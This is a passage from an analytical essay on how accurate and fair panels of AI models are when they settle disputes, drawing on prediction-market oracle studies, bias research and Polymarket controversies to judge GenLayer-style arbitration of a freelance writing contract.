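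Answer keys can also be wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. Six of those questions were faulty because the key marked the wrong answer as correct or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare among the more than 12,000 questions, and they don't explain the general pattern. But when nearly every model on a panel gives the same answer and the key disagrees, there is good reason to check the key.

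### When pooling models helps

Mixed panels usually beat their average member, but they often fail to beat their best one. Fortuna and Bertalanič found this even when they looked for the five models that worked best together, and their result fits with the other two measurements:

| Test | Average model | Best model | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models (Manrique and colleagues) | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
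| Pairs of sentences, nine models (Kohli) | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Maths, science and general knowledge, five models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 61.0% | 86.8% | 83.2% |

Kohli's panel scored closest to its best model on these sentence pairs, where all nine models were similarly strong. On the other two sets of questions, the best model scored 6.5 and 2.5 points higher than the panel.

*Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) reports a clear gain over the best model on a set of legal questions. The best single combination of model and prompt scored 84.9%. One model voting with three different prompts scored 87.2%, and a plain vote of nine model-and-prompt combinations from several families scored 91.9%. Llama tended to say yes when the answer was no, while the other four models tended to say no when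 the answer was yes, so they often corrected each other. Models from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, compared with 11.4% for models from the same family. The gain may be smaller on new questions, because the researchers measured it on the ones they used to develop the system.

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) uses 767,520 answers to multiple-choice questions and a test in digital forensics to explain when such gains occur. Equal votes work well for models that are close in strength and make different mistakes. In the forensics test, one of the two models was much weaker, and adding it helped only when it had between a twelfth and a sixth of the total weight. A panel that gives every validator one vote can't reduce a weaker model's weight in this way.

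Finding models that are both strong and different takes some care. On the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing five models. The five most accurate models were mostly from OpenAI, and as a group they were wrong 17.0% of the time. When each new model was chosen for what it added to the others, the group came from several companies and was wrong 16.3% of the time. This small improvement required a large set of questions with known answers, both to choose the models and to learn how to combine their votes.

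Douven (2026) also needed past answers to train the weighted combination of 15 models in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*. The answers came from prediction markets, and the combination outperformed every individual model. The weights tended to favour models whose errors differed from the others' rather than models that were accurate on their own. GenLayer draws its validators at random, so nobody selects them to complement each other. Such weights would also be difficult to learn for disputes about article quality, because there is no record of right answers.

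Numbers are easier to pool than yes-or-no verdicts because one model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič asked five small models from different developers for rough estimates of quantities, the models' combined estimates had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best single model. Pooling would help a contract that paid according to the average of five scores, but in GenLayer's quality-scoring example the panel only accepts or rejects the leader's score.

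Comparing models' reasons can also recover some of the correct answers that a majority vote rejects. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system that finds the step where several models' arguments diverge and has another model judge which branch is better supported. It beat majority voting by about 3 points on average. On school maths problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it picked the right answer 65% of the time. All the models were small, and faulty steps are unusually easy to spot in maths. GenLayer's validators produce reasons, but they vote on the result.

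### Whether opposite biases cancel

A mixed panel might be fairer than a single model even if it is no more accurate, because its members' biases can offset each other under the right conditions. *CoEval* (2026) examined a panel of four models that scored written answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.18 between length and score), while a small open model tended to give them higher scores (+0.23). The panel's average score had a correlation of 0.01 with length, too small to distinguish from zero.

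Averaging the scores cancelled the biases because the strong models in this panel penalised length and the weak ones rewarded it. Replacing the weak models with better ones might therefore have brought the bias back. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found more generally that panels of two to five models were less biased than single models when judging sentiment and toxicity. Adding the second model brought the largest improvement, and varying the prompts and rating scales as well as the models helped further.

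Political bias is a harder case because most models lean the same way. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises earlier tests, including one in which most of 24 models gave left-of-centre answers and another in which 76% of 43 models preferred the Democratic side in the 2024 US presidential race. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on real parliamentary motions and found that leading models were consistently left-leaning or centrist.

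Some models do lean in opposite political directions when they summarise the news. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles. Smaller versions of Qwen2.5 produced the most left-leaning summaries, while those from two versions of Gemma-3 were more than 60% right-leaning. Centrist content was scarce throughout. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models wrote mostly neutral summaries, though Gemini leaned somewhat to the right and GPT slightly to the left.

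Even when validators' models lean both ways, a majority vote amplifies the more common leaning instead of balancing the two. Suppose 60% of validators run a model that would favour the left-wing party to a dispute, and 40% run one that would favour the right-wing party. A random panel of five would favour the left-wing party 68% of the time, and a panel of 11 would do so 75% of the time. If the split were 76 to 24, as in the test on the US election, a panel of five would side with the larger group 91% of the time. An appeal would make that outcome even more likely.

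It is also hard to predict which bias a case will bring out. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire and then put 48 real Swiss referendums to nine leading models. The models showed the familiar left-wing lean on the questionnaire, but on the referendums the nine agreed most with centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. Balancing left against right would not correct this caution, which in a contract would favour whichever side benefits from a no.

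### What a growing panel converges on

The mathematical result behind GenLayer's design is weaker than Condorcet's theorem. In *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus*, José María Lago (2025) argues that as validators are added, their verdict becomes almost certain to match the one the whole population of validators would reach. Lago defines p as the probability that a validator votes with that eventual majority, whereas Condorcet's p is the probability that a voter is right. If a fraction α of validators are malicious, p must be at least 1/(2(1 − α)), which is 0.556 with 10% malicious validators and 0.714 with 30%. Lago states explicitly that the system converges on the majority view of its validators, not on external "truth".

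This result is close to automatic when the question is yes-or-no and every validator is honest. More than half of the validators hold the majority view by definition, so one drawn at random is more likely than not to hold it. The panel works like an opinion poll of the validators, and a bigger poll is more reliable. The size needed depends on how evenly the validators are split. If 80% would pay the writer, most of a five-validator panel will agree with them 94.2% of the time. If only 51% would, that figure falls to 52%, and even a panel of 1,001 reaches only 74%. Lago is right that the error shrinks exponentially, but in close cases it shrinks so slowly that the outcome still depends largely on which validators are drawn.

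Lago also argues that validators can all run the same model and still be independent if they use different random seeds, just as several rolls of one loaded die are independent. That is correct for any single question, including the hard cases in the example above, where independent errors made the wrong verdict more certain. When Fortuna and Bertalanič increased the randomness in one model's answers, the correlation fell but the majority became no more accurate, because the extra variety consisted of different wrong answers.

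Lago accepts that validators that use the same model may converge on a biased answer. He suggests giving them different roles, such as a sceptical lawyer, an investigative journalist and a financial auditor. Results on the legal questions suggest that this would help a little. Using three prompts for one model added 2.3 points to the best single score, while mixing model families and prompts added 7.

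The verdict then depends on which models the validators run. If operators choose their own models, as blocmates reports, the majority view can change whenever enough of them switch to a newer or cheaper one. A writer could lose in March and win in June with the same article and contract, even if every validator was honest both times.

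## How accurate are AI panels where the answer can be checked?

Prediction markets are convenient for testing AI panels because they provide thousands of questions with recorded answers. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) uses 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on subjects such as elections, sport and entertainment. Kalshi's staff settle each question by checking sources they named in advance, and the paper treats their rulings as the correct answers.

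The panel consisted of GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Kota's tables label GPT-5 Nano as GPT-4o, an older model, so it isn't certain which of the two voted. All the markets closed in or after May 2025, so the models are unlikely to have learned the outcomes in training. For each question, a search engine collected up to ten sources, none published more than a day after the market's resolution date, and all three models read the same extracts. Each model then answered yes or no, stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and gave its reasons.

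| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| GPT-5 Nano alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.11% |

For comparison, answering no to every question would have scored 59%. In the confidence-weighted vote, each model's vote counts in proportion to its stated confidence, so one very confident model can outvote two doubtful ones. GenLayer gives every validator one vote, as in the plain majority vote.

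The majority vote got six more questions right than DeepSeek did alone, and the weighted vote got 12 more. Kota calls the weighted vote's advantage over DeepSeek significant but reports no test of it. The 1,189 questions come from only 703 markets, so many of them are not independent, and a gain of 12 could well be luck.

A panel of three models that were each right 82% of the time and made independent errors would have been right about 91% of the time. But the actual models' errors had correlations of 0.529 to 0.689, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

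Some of that correlation probably comes from the shared evidence, since all three models can easily miss a fact that none of their ten sources mentions. GenLayer's validators fetch their own copies of the evidence, but if the contract names the web pages, they all read the same ones. Validators that searched the web independently might make more varied mistakes, though Kota did not test this.

### Where the panel went wrong

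Accuracy varied much more between subjects than between methods. These are the results for the confidence-weighted vote in the larger categories, and for whichever single model did best in each:

| Category | Questions | Panel | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
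| Mentions (whether someone will say a certain word) | 52 | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% | 62.0% |

The panel's largest gain in right answers was in politics, where it got about ten more than the best single model. At least one model dissented on 24% of the politics questions. On elections the panel did worse than the best single model, because two wrong models sometimes outvoted a right one. The last column slightly overstates how well a single model would do in practice, since nobody could have known beforehand which model would do best in each category.

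Kota sorts the errors into types by reading the models' reasoning. One type is retrieval failure, where the search didn't find the fact that mattered. For example, one question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered no.

In a temporal error, the models misjudge what the dates of their sources imply. In one example, they were asked whether the S&P 500 share index had risen above 6,699.99 by the start of 2026. They had ten forecasts from 2023 and 2024 but no actual prices. They reasoned correctly that a forecast doesn't prove a rise, but then answered no, even though the forecasts didn't rule out a rise either.

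Kota uses "hallucination" for both invented facts and invented readings of the question. All three models gave wrong answers when asked whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One treated the question as being about a performer called Star, and the other two answered that the word was missing from the lyrics.

Kota's example of a shared bias is the question of whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of roughly $825 billion, but none said that the bill had become law, so all three models answered no. Kota counts this as a misreading of evidence that was present, but it looks at least as much like another retrieval failure, because the sources lacked the fact that the models needed to answer yes.

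In all four examples the right answer was yes and the models unanimously said no. Four examples chosen by the researcher don't establish a general tendency, but there is a plausible reason for the pattern. A source can confirm that something happened, but very few sources report that something didn't, so a model with incomplete evidence will tend to conclude that it didn't. In a contract dispute, that would hurt the party that has to prove something happened. If the $500 agreement required the writer to interview two turbine engineers and the evidence file contained only the finished article, the panel might well find that he hadn't interviewed them.

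An appeal would do little to correct such errors, since 11 models reading the same ten sources would probably make the same mistake as three. Kota suggests letting models decline to answer, which the experiment didn't allow. Internet Court's "undetermined" option would allow this if its models actually used it.

### When the models debate first

Kota also had the models debate before voting. Each model first answered alone, then read the other two models' answers and reasons, without being told which model had written them, and could change its answer. The final vote was 76.11% accurate, lower than any of the three models had scored alone.

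Kota attributes the drop to "persuasive error propagation". Suppose one model correctly concludes that a company has announced a merger, while the other two mistake the announcement for a rumour. The dissenting model reads two confident explanations of why the report doesn't count, finds nothing it can refute, and switches. In arithmetic, a model can check every step of an argument, and Kota cites an earlier experiment in which debate raised the accuracy of three models from about 70% to 95%. An argument about what a news report implies often has no step that a model can check, so it is hard for the model to tell whether a fluent argument is correct.

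GPT-5 Nano, whose errors had the least in common with the other models' errors, lost the most accuracy. It changed a right answer to a wrong one 26 times and a wrong answer to a right one only 16 times. DeepSeek, whose errors were most like Llama's, changed three answers from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right.

The mechanism is plausible, but it explains very little of the drop. Across the three models, only 88 of 3,567 answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Undoing those changes puts the models' accuracy before the debate at only 75% to 76%, five to seven points below their scores in the first experiment. Kota describes this opening round as identical to independent voting, but the prompt was different. It included an instruction to decide "based only on the evidence provided", which may have made the models more likely to answer no when the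 evidence had gaps. If the wording was the cause, a small change to the prompt lowered accuracy by far more than adding two models raised it.

Agreement reached through debate was little evidence that the answer was right. The models disagreed at first on 187 questions. Debate brought them to a unanimous answer on 58 of these, and that answer was right 56.9% of the time. They still disagreed on the other 129, where the final verdict was right 52.7% of the time. A client who saw only the final three-to-none vote could not tell that the panel had started out divided.

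In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) studied what happens when models are shown each other's opinions without any evidence. The experiments used eight open models and 45 claims, including common myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. Each prompt made it appear that the model had already assigned a probability to a claim, then gave the probability somebody else had assigned. Dhayalkar measured how far the model's estimate moved, and used over 73,000 such measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 copies of each model.

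In the simulations, populations of four of the eight models ended up confidently rating false claims as true. Each exchange shifted the average estimate slightly, and the shifts added up. When two copies of the smallest model exchanged opinions, their average estimate rose by about 0.23 if the claim was true and by 0.25 if it was false, so the exchange made them more likely to accept the claim without assessing whether it was true. How the copies were connected made almost no difference to their final estimates.

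Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 copies for eight rounds. On false claims, groups of a mid-sized Qwen model finished at an average probability of 0.73, a Gemma model at 0.79 and a Llama model at 0.14. These groups discussed only two false claims, and all the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The results show that repeated discussion can create confidence without evidence, and that some models are much more prone to this than others. They don't show that current GPT or Claude models would behave the same way.

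GenLayer's usual design avoids most of this risk because validators work out their own answers and don't debate. The risk is greater when validators only check the leader's answer, a looser test that GenLayer now discourages.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

Kota's most useful result is about when to trust the vote. The table groups the independent majority verdicts by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence reached 0.91, the median across all questions.

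| Vote and confidence | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 56.52% |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.18% |

Kota proposes that a network settle a case automatically only if the vote is unanimous and confidence is high, and send the rest to people. On these questions, the network would settle 47% of cases itself and get 551 of those 563 cases right. Unanimity alone would be a much weaker filter, because 114 of the panel's 203 wrong verdicts were unanimous.

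The 97.87% figure does not cover the other 626 questions. The majority was right on 986 questions in total, so it must have been right on 435 of those 626, or 69.5%. With confidence-weighted voting, the figure is 70.4%. About 30% of the verdicts on the doubtful half would be wrong, and a network that advertised its accuracy on the confident half would still need a way to handle the doubtful questions.

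It could hand the 626 cases to human arbitrators, as Kota intends. If the arbitrators got them all right, the combined system would be 99.0% accurate, and if they got 90% right, it would be 93.7% accurate. But more than half of all cases would then take as long and cost as much as a human decision, plus the cost of the models. For a $500 article, that removes most of the reason for using AI.

Returning "undetermined" would be cheaper, but somebody would still have to decide what happens to the money. The network could also issue the verdicts and tell the parties that this kind of verdict is right about 70% of the time, but the losing side probably wouldn't accept that.

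Allen and colleagues describe other ways to deal with errors. A network can handle only small sums, so that no single mistake is disastrous, or it can publish the AI's answer and give people time to challenge it. Allowing challenges takes less work than reviewing every doubtful case, but it relies on somebody noticing the mistake and having enough at stake to object.

GenLayer's appeals work roughly like such challenges, except that models decide them and a split vote doesn't trigger an appeal. To use Kota's rule, a contract's developer would have to collect every model's confidence, because the network stores only the leader's result. The developer would also have to choose the cut-off in advance, whereas Kota calculated 0.91 from the same questions the panel was answering. Models also differ in how much confidence they tend to report.

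The share of cases that a network could settle automatically would probably also be lower than 47%. Kota's questions are a cross-section of Kalshi's markets, and many would have been easy for most people to answer. A case like the $500 article reaches a panel only if the client refuses to pay, so most easy cases would never get there.

The parties also cannot easily screen out likely disputes when they draft the agreement. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket markets, half of which had later ended in a dispute, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

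### Tests against Polymarket's results

Companies that sell oracles have run larger tests, each using one AI system instead of a panel. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a test of GPT-4o on Polymarket markets with over $100,000 in bets each. Chainlink's software rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected complete web pages, and had the model extract an answer from them. UMA (2025) reported on its Optimistic Truth Bot, which posts answers to live Polymarket questions without affecting the result. Wen and colleagues separately tested five models that could search the web on 259 markets where someone had formally disputed the proposed answer.

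| Test | Questions | Score | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlink, GPT-4o | 1,660 large markets | 89.3% | Polymarket's recorded outcomes |
| UMA, Truth Bot | Over 3,000 markets | About 78% | Outcomes settled through UMA |
| Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 | 259 disputed markets | 89.6% | UMA's final rulings |
| Wen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same 259 | 88.0% | UMA's final rulings |
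| Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o | The same 259 | 78.4% | UMA's final rulings |

Chainlink's accuracy varied widely by topic, from 99.7% on sport to 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. Kota points out that Chainlink didn't check whether GPT-4o had already seen the outcomes in training, and that markets with heavy betting also get heavy press coverage. Both would make the test easier than a dispute over an obscure article. Chainlink doubts that consensus among models would remove their biases, because the models increasingly share training data.

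UMA's announcement opens by claiming "upwards of 90%" accuracy for its bot, but the figure for all markets is about 78%. Accuracy reaches 95% only when the count excludes markets that ended in an even split or with a ruling that the answer had come too early. A working oracle can't exclude those markets, because they can't be identified beforehand. Still, the bot had improved a lot from a prototype about a year earlier, which UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) puts at roughly 60%.

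The bot also gets help from people. UMA (2025) later explained that the bot starts work only after a person has proposed an answer, which suggests that the evidence exists. A checking program then rejects the bot's answer if Polymarket's bettors put the opposite outcome at 85% or more. The bot's score therefore partly measures the bettors' judgment. A panel judging the $500 article would have no betting market to consult.

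On sports results and asset prices, the Truth Bot was 99.3% accurate. For these questions it writes a short program that gets the score or price directly from a database. Kota's panel, which had to find prices in search results, scored 66.1% on crypto. The two sets of questions differ, but the gap suggests that when a database holds the answer, querying it directly matters much more than adding models.

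Allen and colleagues compare the Chainlink and UMA results with an "overall accuracy" of 98.2% for human answers, and conclude that models make significantly more errors than people. People may well be more accurate than the bot, but the UMA announcement cited in the paper doesn't establish this, because its 98.2% is the share of human proposals that nobody disputed. Under UMA's rules, an undisputed proposal becomes the official answer, so it automatically matches the answer key even if it is false. The bot's answers have to match an outcome that somebody else proposed.

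UMA also says that more than 80% of disputes arise because somebody proposed an answer before the event was over. This may explain why the better models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did so well on disputed markets. If a bettor claims victory in the 80th minute of a football match and another objects, the market counts as disputed, but anyone can answer the question an hour later. In the typical case Wen and colleagues describe, a new proposal follows the dispute and the market then settles, so some of the "rulings" may be unchallenged second proposals rather than votes.

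The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but that doesn't stop a search engine from returning later articles, so some models may have read about the outcome. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its most common answer. One version of GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on 86% of markets but agreed with UMA on only 71%, so a model's consistency is a poor guide to whether it is right.

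All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher, especially if they could search for missing evidence themselves. Neither GenLayer nor Gensyn appears to have published a comparable figure for its own network. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes general-purpose models as "good enough to settle the long tail of markets", meaning the many small ones, but Gensyn is judging its own product. UMA takes the opposite view, that AI should propose answers and people should decide, but it also has a commercial interest because its product is a human vote.

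### Why subjective disputes should score lower

These scores are best treated as a ceiling for how well a similar panel would judge an article. Kalshi and Polymarket write their questions so that somebody can settle them. A typical question has a deadline, two possible answers and rules for choosing between them, and Kalshi also names its sources in advance. A standard such as "of publishable quality" has none of these. Even among questions written to be settled, the Truth Bot's accuracy fell from 99.3% on sport and prices to 72% on whether a politician had said a particular word, excluding the markets that closed too early. Counting words is tedious and transcripts are often poor, but there is still a correct count.

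The answer keys also favour the models because each key is the platform's own ruling, so a model scores well by agreeing with Kalshi's staff or UMA's voters. This hardly matters for a football result. But in the market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, UMA's voters decided that he hadn't, and a model that looked at the photographs and said he had would have lost a point. Models that interpret questions as the voters do would score better, whether or not that leads to the right answer.

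This means the scores could also be too low, since a model might be right in some of the cases where it disagreed with the key. So the ceiling is a judgement that hasn't been proven. But it would be surprising if models that misjudge a fifth of political questions, even with sources and written rules, did better on a question with neither.

Testing a panel on article quality would also require an answer key, and the obvious candidate is a record of which articles a magazine's editor accepted and rejected. A panel that matched 83% of those decisions would be fairly good at predicting that editor's judgment, but the writer with $500 at stake might reasonably object that he wrote his article for a different editor.

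## What does agreement show when there is no fact to match?

A writer who objects that a panel judged him by the wrong editor's taste has some idea of what would make the verdict right. It might be right because it fits what he and the client meant by the terms they agreed on, because competent readers would understand those terms that way, or because a particular group, such as trade magazine editors, would judge the article that way. He might also accept any verdict reached by a fair procedure. Agreement among models is better evidence that a verdict meets some of these standards than that it meets others. The standards can also give different verdicts in the same case, as four disputes on Polymarket show.

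### Facts and words in four disputes

The market on President Zelensky's suit covered 22 May to 30 June 2025 and required only a photograph or video of him wearing one, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. On 24 June he attended a NATO event in The Hague in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen and colleagues report that some bettors refused to call this a suit because he wore no tie or because the pieces did not match. Protos thought the jacket and trousers looked like the same fabric, and a tailor could have settled whether they were.

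The rest of the argument was about wording. Voters looked for a consensus of credible news reports, and Calvin Hamilton, a UMA community member quoted by DL News, argued that the only question was "if the media believes it is a suit". But people couldn't agree on what the media believed. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* lists the BBC among the outlets that described a suit, while Polymarket Guide's *The NATO Dispute* counts it on the other side, because only the BBC's headline mentioned a "black suit" and the article described a jacket, trousers and shirt. Politico wrote that Zelenskyy "donned a black suit". A community-run Polymarket account had posted "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night", according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*.

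UMA's token holders voted three times, and each time more than 92% of the voting power went against "yes", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market closed as "no" on 8 July. (a16z crypto describes it as having first resolved to "yes", but the guide records only proposals of "yes", which other people quickly disputed.)

In June 2026, bettors disagreed about whether the United States and Iran had reached a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that, to count, the agreement had to state that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end. The two governments had announced a memorandum in time. People who bet "yes" cited statements about an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations",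 according to Daily Tribune's *Crypto bettors divided over U.S.-Iran peace agreement* (2026). Those who bet "no" replied that the memorandum committed the two sides to 60 days of talks on a final agreement, and that it was formally signed only on 17 June, as NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* reported. Over 99% of the voting power backed "yes" while the vote was still open, and "yes" won.

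Frances reports in *US Iran Prediction Market Odds Hit 97%* that President Trump had declared the framework over by early July, after new American strikes and Iranian attacks on shipping. That doesn't prove the voters wrong, because the contract depended on what the agreement indicated, not on how long it would last.

Traders in the Strategy market bet on whether the company, which holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any before 31 May 2026. The Block reports that UMA's voters chose "no". Some traders objected that the company had sold in time and only disclosed the sale later, in a filing with the US securities regulator. If they were right about the date, the only remaining question was whether the contract depended on when the sale happened or when the public could confirm it.

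Venezuela's 2024 presidential election is the only one of the four with a large factual dispute. According to a16z crypto, the official result favoured Nicolás Maduro while credible reporting favoured the opposition, and bettors traded more than $6 million in contracts on the election.

| Dispute | Facts in dispute | Words in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Zelensky's suit | Whether the jacket and trousers matched | What counts as a suit, and as a report of one |
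| Peace with Iran | When the agreement became complete | "Permanent" |
| Venezuela's election | Who received more votes | Which source decides |
| Strategy's bitcoin | Little, once the filing appeared | Whether a sale counts before anyone can confirm it |

Wen and colleagues found that models couldn't predict disputes from the rules alone, and concluded that disputes arise mainly from events rather than from unclear rules. The market on whether Zelensky would wear a suit suggests that the two causes are hard to separate, because the word "suit" seemed clear enough until he wore an outfit that might or might not count as one.

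### What the parties meant

Suppose the client had emailed the writer before they signed the contract: "We want costs and subsidies. We've had plenty about fishermen." The article about fishermen would be off the subject, even though a stranger might accept lost fishing income as part of "the economics of offshore wind". Models that read the email would probably agree with the client, but those that saw only the contract and the article could agree just as strongly with the writer. Adding validators wouldn't help, since none of them would have the email.

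Agreement among most of the models is therefore evidence of what the parties meant only if the parties' intentions left some trace in the file. Sometimes the parties had no shared intention. If the client meant subsidies and the writer honestly meant livelihoods, a unanimous panel can choose one of the two readings, but the parties never agreed on either.

A researcher could measure how well panels infer what the parties to a contract both meant. Before work began, both parties would privately say whether each of a dozen imaginary articles was on the required subject. The panel would later judge the same articles from the contract and the parties' emails, and the researcher would score it on those where the parties had given the same answer.

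This standard is much less useful for a public betting market. Thousands of strangers bought shares in the Strategy market, and they shared little except the published rules. Some may have been betting on a quiet sale in May and others on an announcement. The person who drafted the rules may have had one of these in mind, but bettors could know which only if the rules made it clear.

### What competent readers would say

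The usual alternative is to ask how people who know the language and context would understand the words. A researcher can check this by showing the rules and evidence to several hundred people who have no money at stake and counting their replies.

Counting readers' interpretations may not produce a winner. One careful reader of the Iran contract might notice that "permanently" applies only to "cease", so a statement that hostilities "have ended" would be enough. Another might point out that the market's title referred to a permanent peace deal, and that two governments still negotiating the final terms hadn't made one. The 99% majority in UMA's vote is poor evidence of how disinterested readers would divide, because UMA's voters gain by joining the majority and may have bets on the outcome.

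Models have no bets and have learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing, so they might be good at predicting how people use words. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) tested this in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* with the word "reasonable", which has much the same role in law as "publishable" has in the $500 agreement. They asked 26 models and about 250 people what quantity would be reasonable in each of 25 situations, such as how many weeks a building project may overrun. Each model answered every question 20 times.

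The models' typical answers usually lay within the range of the human ones. On building delays, none of three statistical tests found a difference. But some of the gaps were large:

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
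| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

Patel and colleagues write that no typical answer from the models was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. They also argue that the answers are unlikely to be in the models' training data. However, US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removals, and many American states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice, the same figure nearly every model gave when asked about notice. The models may have been recalling legal rules where people were using their own judgement. If a contract leaves "reasonable" open so that the panel can consider the circumstances, the panel could give a stock figure instead.

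*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, a July 2026 study of which sentences in a text matter most, found a less favourable result. The models agreed with one another several times more than with human readers, and none of the 18 set-ups matched readers better than another reader did. Human readers also agreed poorly among themselves, so there was little human consensus to match. Still, if five validators agree that an article is "mostly about fishermen", their agreement may reflect which passages stand out to a model.

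Agreement among models is some evidence of what words ordinarily mean, and probably good evidence when the meaning is plain. Before relying on it for a borderline word, parties should compare the models' answers with those of human readers on similar examples.

### What a named group would judge

The parties can also say whose judgement counts. They might define "publishable" to mean that most editors of energy magazines would print the article. The writer could no longer complain that he had a different editor in mind, and the question would have an answer that someone could find by asking editors.

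Asking five editors about every article would cost too much for a $500 contract. But a company that commissions articles regularly could have them judge 50 and compare their majority view with the panel's. If the two usually matched, the panel's verdict on the next article would be good evidence of what the editors would say. It matters which group is asked. In the Venezuelan market, election officials and the press gave opposite answers, so even a perfect prediction of one group would have been wrong about the other.

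Without such a comparison, it is risky to assume that a model's opinion represents any particular group. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models' answers with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The models' opinions were closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and Chile than to those of people in Myanmar or Egypt. Changing the prompt's language moved the answers closer to those of people who speak that language in over 82% of 240 tests. A client in Tokyo and a writer in Lima might therefore have reason to prefer different prompt languages.

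On the "reasonable" questions, Patel and colleagues found that models' answers were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. The differences were small. The average similarity was 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women, where 1 means an identical pattern of answers. The models also seemed to favour companies, for example by accepting longer bans on working for competitors, and this could matter more in a dispute between a company and a freelancer. The study wasn't designed to detect this, and its authors call the findings preliminary.

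Telling models to play editors would help only partly. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models overestimate how common the leading opinion is within a social group. If 60% of editors would print the piece, a panel of models playing editors could easily vote five to nothing to print it. The verdict would match the majority of editors, but the vote would mislead the writer and client about how closely editors were split.

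### How unanimity can hide a division

The best evidence on this comes from Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two actions to choose from, and asked ten people to pick one. Then they asked 25 models for advice, 20 times per dilemma, and told them to commit to one option.

On questions that split people about evenly, a single model still gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average. This might only mean that each model is consistent, so the researchers also took one answer from each of ten models from different families. On average, over 83% of those answers matched the most common one. This is far above the 62% or so expected from ten coin tosses, a figure above 50% because the tosses rarely split exactly five-five.

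If 83% of all models favoured one side, a random panel of five would be unanimous 39% of the time, and at least four would agree 80% of the time. For five people drawn at random from an evenly divided public, the figures would be 6% and 38%. A client who saw a five-to-nothing vote would naturally think the case was clear, even though people might be evenly divided about it.

Conversely, even some leading models chose against a strong human consensus in 15–20% of the dilemmas that had one. Taubenfeld and colleagues noticed tendencies that the models shared, such as encouraging people to express their feelings when most of the human judges preferred composure. These were personal dilemmas rather than contract disputes, and the models were instructed to commit to a choice, which removed the hedging they often produce. But a panel that has to choose between paying the writer and refunding the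 client is under much the same instruction.

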